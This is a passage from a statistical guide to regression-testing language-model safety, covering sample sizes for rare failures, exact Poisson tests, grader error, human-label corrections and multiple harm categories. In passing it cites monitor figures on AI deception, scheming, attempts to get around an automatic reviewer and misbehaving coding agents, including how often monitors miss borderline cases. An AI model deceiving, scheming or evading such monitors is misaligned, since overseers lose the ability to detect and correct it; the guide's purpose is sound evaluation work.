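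NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) applies such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, also describes using the statistical models to compare a set of word problems about tables with a set of logic problems. The language models averaged about 83% on both sets. They answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next. Repeated answers would therefore help more on the logic problems, and new items would help more on the table problems.

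Mandujano Reyes shows that mixed models and clustered errors agree when the correlation between items in the same group is the same for every pair and every group. If some templates are much more repetitive than others, the two can differ because the mixed model uses a single pooled value. The clustered error still estimates the right variance in that case.

Mixed models can also go wrong without any obvious sign. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. The first analysis included a random effect for subject but not for question, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the question effect reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test. The first analysis had lost most of the benefit of giving the models the same questions, and would have needed about 46% more questions to reach the same precision. In simulations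 with weakly grouped pass/fail data, a mixed model sometimes estimated the group variance as exactly zero and so ignored the grouping. Safety tests with few flips seem especially prone to this.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a Bayesian approach. The evaluator states in advance what values are plausible, and the statistical model combines this with the data. Estimates for groups with few results move towards the average of the other groups, which Luettgau and colleagues say keeps the estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They tested four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, and on most tasks an AI model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of success differ between tasks, fitted these results better than an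 ordinary binomial model.

This approach is attractive for expensive agent tests, but the number of groups still limits its statistical power. A test built from 40 templates samples only 40 templates, however many items each one produces. With very few groups, the result depends heavily on the prior assumption about how much groups vary. In the framework's comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the statistical model uses only each benchmark's total score, which discards the pairing of items.

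Luettgau and colleagues treat two models' performance as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies inside the wider one. This rule is a bigger problem for regression testing. A new version tested on very few items will have a wide interval that could easily contain the old version's, so a lack of data could be mistaken for evidence of safety.

A t test on template averages or a clustered standard error seems the better default for deciding whether a version has regressed, because both require fewer assumptions than a mixed model. Mixed models are more useful for planning the next evaluation, because their variance estimates indicate whether to add templates, variants or repeated answers.

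## When failures are rare

The 2% failure rate in the running example is high for some kinds of harm. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites lower figures from OpenAI's reports. A monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of o1's responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer.

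If the old version fails 0.1% of items and the new one 0.2%, V is 0.002995 and Δ is 0.001. The formula for separate samples gives about 18,500 items per version. This is twenty times as many as in the running example, where the failure rate also doubles.

| Old rate → new rate | Items per version | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 2% → 4% | 900 | 18 and 36 |
| 0.5% → 1% | 3,680 | 18 and 37 |
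| 0.1% → 0.2% | 18,500 | 19 and 37 |
| 0.01% → 0.02% | 185,000 | 19 and 37 |

The expected number of failures hardly changes. When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so V is close to p_old + p_new. If the new rate is r times the old one, the formula becomes

n × p_old = (z_α + z_β)² × (r + 1)/(r − 1)²

The left-hand side is the number of failures to expect from the old version. For a doubling of the failure rate, it is 6.18 × 3, or about 18.5, whatever the old version's rate. Items that both versions pass add almost nothing to the precision, so rarer failures require more items to produce the same count.

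Giving both versions the same items helps as much as before. If the versions share half of the old version's failures, as in the running example, 0.2% of items flip and the evaluator needs about 12,400 shared items. About 25 of them flip, the same number as in that example.

### Why the noncentral approximations fail

Both noncentral distributions are derived from normal variables, but when only two or three failures are expected, the failure count is far from normally distributed. A count with a mean of 1 is zero 37% of the time, can't go lower, and occasionally reaches 4 or 5. The test statistic therefore takes only a few possible values, and its distribution can be lopsided.

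The standard error is also unreliable, because it is estimated from the same few failures. If the old version doesn't fail at all, its estimated variance is zero, although its true variance isn't. If neither version fails, z is undefined, because the difference and its standard error are both zero.

If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and each version is tested on 1,000 items, the expected number of failures is one for the old version and two for the new. The normal approximation gives a power of 14%, but the exact test described below has a power of only about 2%. It would detect the regression less often than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time.

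Pearson's test and the Wald test are less accurate when the two versions answer different numbers of items, because the skew in the two counts no longer cancels. If the old version has answered 10,000 items and the new one 1,000, and both fail 0.1% of the time, Pearson's test flags a regression in about 7% of comparisons and the Wald test in about 0.5%, when both should do so in 5%.

Software can also mishandle zeros. *Statistical methods on detecting differentially expressed genes for RNA-seq data* simulated pairs of counts with a mean of 5 and tested them at a significance level of 0.1%. The likelihood-ratio test gave false alarms 1.28% of the time. That is close to the 1.3% chance that at least one of the two counts is zero, so the program probably failed when it took the logarithm of zero. A correct calculation should give a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

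### The exact conditional test

The usual remedy for low counts dates from 1940. It is the coin-toss calculation of the exact McNemar test, with failures in place of flips. If the versions answer equal numbers of separate items and fail k times in total, k_new of them by the new version, the one-sided p-value is

p = P(at least k_new heads in k tosses)

If the numbers of items differ, the coin is biased, and the probability of heads is n_new/(n_old + n_new).

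If the old version has no failures, the new one needs at least five for a significant one-sided result. If both versions were equally likely to fail, the probability that all five failures came from the new one would be 1/32, or 3.1%. With only four failures, it would be 1/16, or 6.3%. If the old version has one failure, the new one needs seven, and if the old version has two, the new one needs nine. With fewer than five failures in total, no split is significant. *Statistical tests to compare motif count exceptionalities*, which applies the test to short DNA sequences, omits some power curves from its charts for this reason.

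For an 80% chance of at least five failures, the new version's expected number of failures must be 6.7. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that takes about 6,700 items per version. This is the most favourable case, where the old version never fails.

A large ratio between two small failure counts can therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with an added set of instructions and 1 in 72 without it. Fisher's exact test, which is nearly the same calculation as the one above, gave a two-sided p-value of 0.116. The one-sided value is half that, 0.058, which is still above 5%. *PresenceBench* describes the imbalance as a source of hypotheses and does not claim that the instructions reduced safety.

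Like the exact McNemar test, this test is too cautious. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) proposes an alternative, the E-test, which doesn't treat the total as fixed. It estimates a shared failure rate from all the data, then adds up the probabilities of every pair of counts with a z at least as large as the observed one. In the paper's calculations, the E-test's false-alarm rate seldom exceeded the nominal level, and when it did, the excess was negligible.

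In one of their examples, a buyer finds no weed seeds in a sample of clover seed before shipping and three in an equal sample afterwards. The two-sided p-value is 0.25 from the conditional test and 0.088 from the E-test. The one-sided values are half these, 0.125 and 0.044, so three failures against none would be enough to detect a regression with the E-test. With the mid-p version of the conditional test, it would take four. At a failure rate of 0.1%, these thresholds reduce the number of items needed from 6,700 to about 4,300 for the E-test and 5,500 for the mid-p test.

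The difference is smaller when the old version also fails now and then. This table assumes an old failure rate of 0.1%, a one-sided test and 80% power. The last two columns are converted from sample sizes in Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, who searched in steps equivalent to 500 or 2,000 items, so the true requirements may be a little lower.

| New rate | Normal formula | Exact conditional test | E-test |
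|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 61,700 | 66,000 | 62,000 |
| 0.2% | 18,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.3% | 6,200 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.7% | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The normal formula is still a decent planning guide when it predicts a dozen or more failures from the two versions together, as long as both answer the same number of items. For the analysis, mid-p again seems a better default than the exact test, and so does the E-test. The Python library statsmodels offers all three tests in its function `test_poisson_2indep`. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a test should treat the total number of failures as fixed, and R. A. Fisher bitterly criticized the first exact test that didn't (Mehta and Senchaudhuri, 2003, *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*).

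When the distribution is lopsided, there is more than one way to define "at least as extreme" in a two-sided exact test. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, compares 2 events in 17,877 with 10 in 20,000 and gets a p-value of 0.042 under one definition and 0.061 under another. A one-sided test avoids this ambiguity and gives a p-value of 0.030.

### What a clean run shows

A version that passes every item may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true rate is p, it passes n independent items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small medical trials:

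upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the **rule of three** because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a model has no failures on 500 items, its failure rate is probably below 0.6%. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a study of scheming in which one model never showed a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, which puts the rate below about 0.11%.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to runs with some failures. It is the failure rate at which the version would have had a 5% chance of producing no more failures than it did. In 1,000 items, the bound is 0.30% after no failures, 0.47% after one and 1.05% after five.

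Bounding one version's failure rate usually takes far fewer items than comparing two versions. A run of about 3,000 items with no failures puts a version's rate below 0.1%, but detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 18,500 items per version. A regression can also be missed because neither version fails any items. If the old version fails 0.01% of items and the new one 0.05%, both will pass 3,000 items without a failure about one time in six, and no test can then detect the fivefold regression.

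A bound also has its own kind of power. A version with a true rate of 0.05% meets the 0.1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 items without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its rate must be about 0.007%. (An evaluator who only wants to establish that a capability is absent can save items with a sequential test.)

### Normal intervals on small test sets

Many evaluators report a score with a normal 95% interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. When a model passes or fails every item, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so passing all 20 items on a test appears to prove that the model never fails.

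A simulation generated 80,000 test results with 3 to 100 questions each and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

That average understates the problem for rare failures, because most of the simulated rates are far from zero. For a version that fails 2% of 100 items, the normal interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time. For one that fails 0.1% of 500 items, it does so only 39% of the time, because 61% of runs have no failures and give an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of items above which the normal interval is safe. These figures support that decision, since the interval's reliability depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of items.

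For a single version, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a z-test would not reject when the test uses the standard error implied by that rate instead of the observed one. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates with the data. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval valid but wider than necessary. After no failures in 500 items, the choice hardly matters because the upper ends of all three two-sided 95% intervals lie between 0.73% and 0.76%.

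To compare two versions, Bowyer and colleagues favour the Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one is worse than the other. If both are tested on the same number of items, and the old version has no failures and the new one has four, the probability that the new one is worse is 97%.

The uniform starting assumption is risky when failures are rare, however. Suppose the old version had no failures in 10,000 items and the new one had none in 500. The method gives a 95% probability that the new version is worse, even though the results differ only in the number of items tested. When those numbers are very unequal, an evaluator should use an exact test or a starting assumption that both versions' failure rates are probably close to zero.

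### Existing test sets at low failure rates

In Kaur's audit of eight public test suites, seven have enough prompts to show that a version's failure rate is below 1%, which takes 299 prompts without a failure. Telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes far more, 3,679 prompts per version. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

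The table gives Kaur's simulated power for four suites, a recalculation with the normal formula, and the chance that a version with a 0.1% failure rate passes every prompt.

| Suite | Prompts | Power, 1% against 0.5% (Kaur) | Same, by the normal formula | Chance of a clean pass at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16.0% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20.5% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 59% |
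| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59.2% | 12% |

The two sets of power figures agree well. An evaluator who used the exact conditional test on AdvBench would have lower power, about 13%.

These figures account only for the number of prompts in each suite. They assume the same failure rates for every suite, based on sparse published estimates. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a 1% harmful-response rate doesn't directly apply to either. A suite of strong jailbreaks could have far more power than its size suggests, because models fail it more often.

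Kaur also calculates how much a clean run should change an evaluator's beliefs. If the true failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a run with no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a probability of 44%.

### Making failures more common

The easiest way to reduce the number of items needed is to use harder ones. If jailbreaks raise the two versions' failure rates from 0.1% and 0.2% to 10% and 20%, the required number of items falls from 18,500 to about 155 per version.

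This assumes that the ratio between the versions' failure rates stays the same under attack. If the attack instead adds the same amount to both rates, taking them to 10% and 10.1%, the evaluator needs about 1.1 million items and would have needed fewer with the plain prompts. The versions might also differ only under attack or only in ordinary use. A regression on jailbreaks is worth knowing about in itself, but is only indirect evidence about rare failures on ordinary requests.

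Kaur makes a related point about expert attacks. If an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at an assumed failure rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both models, its failure provides no evidence.

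Graded scores can help too, because mildly harmful responses are more common than severe ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader that scores each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counts only 0.75 and above as harmful. If 2% of responses score above zero and that share doubles along with the severe failures, 900 items per version are enough to detect the increase.

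Counting milder failures to detect a rise in severe ones assumes that the two rise together. A new version might say slightly more in response to borderline requests while refusing dangerous ones as often as before, or it might refuse only the dangerous ones less often. Counting milder failures also adds grader errors, which can outnumber the real failures when the true rate is 0.1%.

### Estimating rates from output probabilities

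A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write, so an evaluator with access to those probabilities can learn about failures that haven't appeared in testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a failure rate is far below one in n, n samples will almost always contain no failures, so they can't distinguish a rate of one in ten billion from a much lower one.

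Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample responses from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated rate = average of (harmful or not) × (probability under the original / probability under the altered model)

This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate failure rates of around 0.01%. It requires access to the model's internals and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model rarely produces one of the original's kinds of failure, the estimate from a sample of practical size will usually be too low.

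Their brute-force results also show that testing one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

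In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one. They keep moving the sampling budget towards half-written responses that seem to be heading for a failure. This relies on the model's internal state showing some sign of the failure before it occurs.

Reichherzer and colleagues' method is the closest to a regression test, because it compares a model before and after safety training. In their main example, Qwen3-8B was trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts per version typically produced no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to settle the question by counting failures directly.

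Their alternative measures how the training changed the probability of each next word, then shifts those probabilities the opposite way, past the original model's, until failures are common. It uses about 1,000 graded responses from the shifted model to estimate the failure rate and how steeply that rate falls as the shift is reduced, then extends the line back to the two real versions. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Of the four misses, one was too low by a factor of about eight and another was too high by a factor of five.

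The line is valid only if the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling at the same pace, and the evidence comes from one model writing short code. A factor of three is also too coarse for the regressions considered so far. On the short coding tasks, the estimates typically scattered around the direct counts by a factor of about 1.8. If the errors for two versions were independent, a true doubling in the failure rate would be smaller than one standard deviation of the estimated ratio. The errors are probably partly shared, since both estimates come from the same line, but the method still looks better suited to tenfold changes than to twofold ones.

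Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. They estimate the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable logarithmic scale, and use it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that the extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution and that future prompts resemble the test prompts, though attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

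Some estimators can be badly wrong without warning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several on very small models, at failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the failure often found none and estimated the rate as zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Overestimating is usually less of a problem than underestimating for a safety decision, but a regression test needs the error to be the same for both versions, which is not guaranteed.

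Apart from the forecasts across prompts, most of these methods reduce answer luck but not item luck. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

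## When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume the grader labels every response correctly. But the grader is often another language model, which sometimes labels a safe response unsafe or an unsafe one safe. Its **sensitivity** is the share of unsafe responses it labels unsafe, and its **specificity** is the share of safe responses it labels safe.

### How errors shrink the difference

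If a version's true failure rate is p, the grader flags some responses correctly and others by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

If the grader has the same error rates on both versions, the first term cancels when we subtract one version's rate from the other's:

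observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δ

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the responses.

Suppose the grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, so J is 0.88. The grader's errors raise the observed rate from 2% to 3.8% for the old version and from 4% to 5.5% for the new one, which shrinks the difference from 2 percentage points to 1.76. False alarms also increase the variance. With these observed rates, the formula for separate samples gives about 1,760 items per version, compared with 900 for a perfect grader.

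Most of the increase comes from false alarms. The evaluation would need about 1,000 items if the grader missed 10% of unsafe responses but never flagged a safe one, and about 1,510 if it caught every unsafe response but flagged 2% of safe ones. When 98% of responses are safe, flagging 2% of them by mistake produces about as many false alarms as there are unsafe responses.

Grader errors increase the number of items needed much more when failures are rarer. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 18,500 items per version with a perfect grader and about 333,000 with this grader.

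Grader errors reduce the benefit of giving both versions the same items. If the grader's errors on the two responses to an item are independent, they raise the observed flip rate from 4% to 7.4% and the number of shared items needed from 620 to about 1,485. If the grader tends to make the same mistake on both responses, some of its errors cancel and the increase is smaller.

### Error rates of real graders

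*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available safety graders on 50 unsafe and 50 safe human-labelled responses. The last column applies the measured rates to the running example.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Items per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 5,200 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 5,400 |
| HarmBench's grader | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 12,900 |
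| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 19,200 |

These item counts are probably too high for most evaluations, because the responses came from a collection built for comparing graders, and plain refusals should be easier to label. The error rates are also rough, since they come from only 50 responses of each kind. Still, a specificity of 0.88 would be too low for most of the regressions considered here, even though WildGuard's overall accuracy is 93%.

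*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) argues that J is the right measure for choosing a grader to compare models, because accuracy and similar measures depend on how common failures are. J determines how much of the true difference between versions remains in the measured one, but not how noisy the measurement is. A grader with 0.98 sensitivity and 0.90 specificity also has a J of 0.88, yet it would need about 4,400 items per version instead of 1,760. When failures are rare and graders have a similar J, the one with the higher specificity is the better choice.

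### Errors that differ between versions

More items can compensate for errors that affect both versions equally. They can't compensate for errors that affect one version more than the other.

Suppose the true failure rate stays at 2%, but the new version writes differently and the grader's specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.96 on its responses. The observed failure rate rises from 3.8% to 5.7%, so the new version appears almost 2 points worse. With 500 items per version, the test flags this false regression 43% of the time. That rises to 86% with 1,760 items and almost 100% with 5,000, because adding items reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the grader's errors.

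The same kind of error can hide a real regression. If the new version fails 4% of items but the grader's specificity on its responses is 0.998 instead of 0.98, the two versions have the same observed failure rate.

Changes in writing style can shift a grader's error rates by this much or more. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses as stories, and people gave the rewritten responses the same labels as the originals. The share of unsafe responses that HarmBench's grader missed rose from 12% to 36%, and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard instead wrongly flagged more safe responses, 18% rather than 12%. That increase is only three responses, but if it were real, switching to stories would make a model that fails 2% of items appear to regress by about 6 points.

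*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy depended on which model had written the response and which attack had produced it. People labeled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged, so the low accuracy figures describe hard cases, not a typical evaluation. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label. Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that a regression is real.

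The share of failures a grader catches also depends on how obvious they are. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that its monitor for misbehaving coding agents caught 97.6% of clearly serious cases but only 69% of borderline ones, based on 21 and 63 transcripts. If a new version's failures are less obvious than the old one's, the grader will catch a smaller share of them.

### Grading errors in OpenAI's reports

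OpenAI ran into these problems when it compared GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.1 Instant. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the newer version scored lower on a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader, while the rest appeared to be a real regression in some cases in the "illicit" category. The report gives no breakdown, so readers can't tell how large the real regression was. OpenAI also found false alarms in an image test about self-harm and concluded that the model met its launch requirements.

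GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for "hate", down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the observed failure rate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such requests don't violate its policies. The older version presumably translated fewer of these texts, or the grader would have marked it down as well. If so, the grader had a lower specificity on the new version because that version behaved differently in a harmless way. In the same report, OpenAI raises this possibility for a separate measure of invented facts, where removing personal details from conversations may have caused more false alarms for one version than for the other.

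These explanations are plausible, but investigating only the version that did worse is risky. In the running example, the grader flags 3.8% of the old version's responses and 5.5% of the new version's. If people review only the new version's flagged responses and remove the false alarms, its rate drops to 3.6%, and a real doubling of failures looks like a slight improvement. OpenAI does not mention a matching review of the older version's failures in either explanation.

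A fairer method is to review every flagged response from both versions, without telling the reviewers which version produced it. If the reviewers make no mistakes, this raises the specificity to 1 for both versions and removes any bias from false alarms. In the running example, it also cuts the number of items needed per version from 1,760 to about 1,000, and people would read only about 93 responses. This seems the best first step for most regression tests.

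Having people review the responses the grader flagged doesn't correct for differences in the grader's sensitivity between the two versions, because nobody reads the responses it passed. Checking those takes a lot of work, since people would find only about two missed failures in a random sample of 500 from the new version.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

The evaluator can also correct the observed rates using a smaller set of responses that people have labelled. The oldest correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, solves the equation for the observed rate:

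true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models and shows how to include the uncertainty in the grader's estimated error rates. That uncertainty can be large. In one example, the grader correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and it labels 30% of all answers as correct. Even with unlimited machine-graded answers, a 95% interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human labels.

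With so much uncertainty, it may be better to ignore the grader and estimate the failure rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a grader must be for the correction to give a more precise estimate than this. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the failure rate is 2%, the grader must be right more than about 98.1% of the time. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for that task, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for another benchmark.

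*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition for testing whether one model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Its formula implies that the grader in the running example would reduce the evaluator's power to show that a version's failure rate is below 4% when the true rate is 2%.

Measuring the grader's error rates only on the old version and reusing them for the new one can make the bias worse, because dividing by J magnifies the error. For example, if the specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.96 and the evaluator corrects both versions with the old value, the new version's unchanged 2% rate appears as 4.2%.

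*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The grader's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. This is an extreme case, with a poor grader and two unrelated models. Two versions of one model would probably differ less.

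Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference, but warns that an interval containing zero doesn't make it safe to share one correction between models. On the maths questions the interval contained zero, yet the shared correction made a true gap of 0.3 points look like a clear gap of 8.9 points in the wrong direction. Checking that the error rates match also takes at least as much data as the original problem. If specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.96, false alarms rise from 2% to 4%, and detecting that change with 80% power takes about 900 human-confirmed safe responses from each version.

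### How many human labels the test needs

The safer approach is to label a random subset of each version's responses. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines such a subset with the machine-graded responses:

estimate = failure rate in the human-labelled subset + weight × (share flagged among the other responses − share flagged in the subset)

If the grader flags a larger share of the subset than of the other responses, the subset probably contains unusually many failures, and the second term lowers the estimate. The grader's errors affect both shares equally on average, so they cancel. The original method sets the weight to 1, and a later version, PPI++, uses the weight that minimises the variance.

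Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more or less common in the human-labelled set than in the test. Evaluators can avoid this bias by drawing the human-labelled set at random from the test.

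The size of the subset enters the power calculation through R², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with plenty of machine-graded responses, the grader reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of about R². For two versions with separate items, the number of human labels per version is

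n = (z_α + z_β)² × [V_old × (1 − R²_old) + V_new × (1 − R²_new)] / Δ²

where V_old is p_old(1 − p_old), and likewise for the new version. In the running example, R² is 0.42 for the old version and 0.57 for the new one. The table compares the methods for 80% power, assuming unlimited machine-graded responses and separate human labels for each version.

| Method | Human labels per version |
|---|---|
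| Human labels alone | 900 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 870 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | 680 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (PPI++) | 430 |

The 430 human labels have an effective sample size of 900, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines the term. The saving is smaller when machine-graded responses are limited. The evaluator needs about 610 human labels per version with 1,000 additional machine-graded responses, and 470 with 5,000. If both versions answer the same items and the grader's errors are independent, the evaluator needs human labels for both responses on about 360 items.

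The saving depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.98, R² would fall to 0.12 and 0.21, and the evaluator would need about 730 human labels per version. Chen, Guo and Li found even less benefit in a medical example, where 1.8% of skin images showed melanoma and the aim was to detect a change of one percentage point. Their best image model ranked the images fairly well but reduced the number of expert labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. In a study of two common cell types, a good predictor reduced the number from 785 to 306.

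Their formulas assume roughly normal estimates, and in their simulations the formulas were mildly optimistic when the human-labelled set was very small. A subset of 430 responses from the old version contains only about nine unsafe ones, so an evaluator should treat 430 as a minimum. The method is unbiased on average but can still give a poor estimate in a single test. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, three times the true gap.

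*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the automatic scores, and adding corrections only if they improve the result given the total cost. Reviewing every flagged response fits this advice. Reviewing a random sample of the passed responses as well can give a rough check on the grader's sensitivity.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers checked 90 of their hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. That is good agreement for difficult responses, but a 5% error rate on ordinary ones would exceed both failure rates in the running example. For a regression of this size, at least two people should label each flagged response independently and settle any disagreements before anyone compares the versions.

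## Many harm categories, many releases and early looks at the data

Safety evaluations usually report separate results for violence, self-harm, hate, illegal advice and other kinds of harm, and each extra category adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten categories each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and their results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for an unchanged model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty categories, it is about 64%. The chance of a false alarm also rises when a developer tests every release or checks the results of one test several times.

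### One test or ten

Suppose an evaluation has ten categories of equal size, both versions answer the same items, and McNemar's test is applied to each category separately. Suppose also that 4% of items flip in every category and that Δ is 2 points in any category that regresses. Each item in a regressing category then adds 0.01 to that category's λ, as in the running example.

The evaluator could run one joint test by adding the ten McNemar statistics. Adding independent noncentral chi-squared variables also adds their degrees of freedom and their λs, so the total has ten degrees of freedom, and its λ is the sum of the λs of the categories that regressed. But each category contributes about 1 to the total even if nothing has changed, so the critical value is much higher and detecting a real regression requires a larger λ.

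| Degrees of freedom | Critical value at 5% | λ for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 11.07 | 12.83 |
| 10 | 18.31 | 16.24 |

A Bonferroni correction keeps the ten tests separate and divides α by ten. Each one-sided test then has a significance level of 0.5%, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.576. This holds the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%, even if the categories' results are correlated. Detecting a regression in one category then requires a λ of (2.576 + 0.842)², or about 11.7, in that category, compared with 6.18 if it were the only one tested.

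The evaluator could also ignore the categories and pool all the flips. If one category regresses, its surplus of bad flips stays the same, but ten times as many flips contribute noise, so the pooled test keeps a tenth of that category's λ. If all ten regress equally, pooling loses none of the λ, and the test needs a λ of 6.18 from all the items together.

| Method | Items per category if one regresses | If three regress | If all ten regress |
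|---|---|---|---|
| Joint chi-squared test | 1,620 | 540 | 160 |
| Ten tests with Bonferroni | 1,170 | 560 | 240 |
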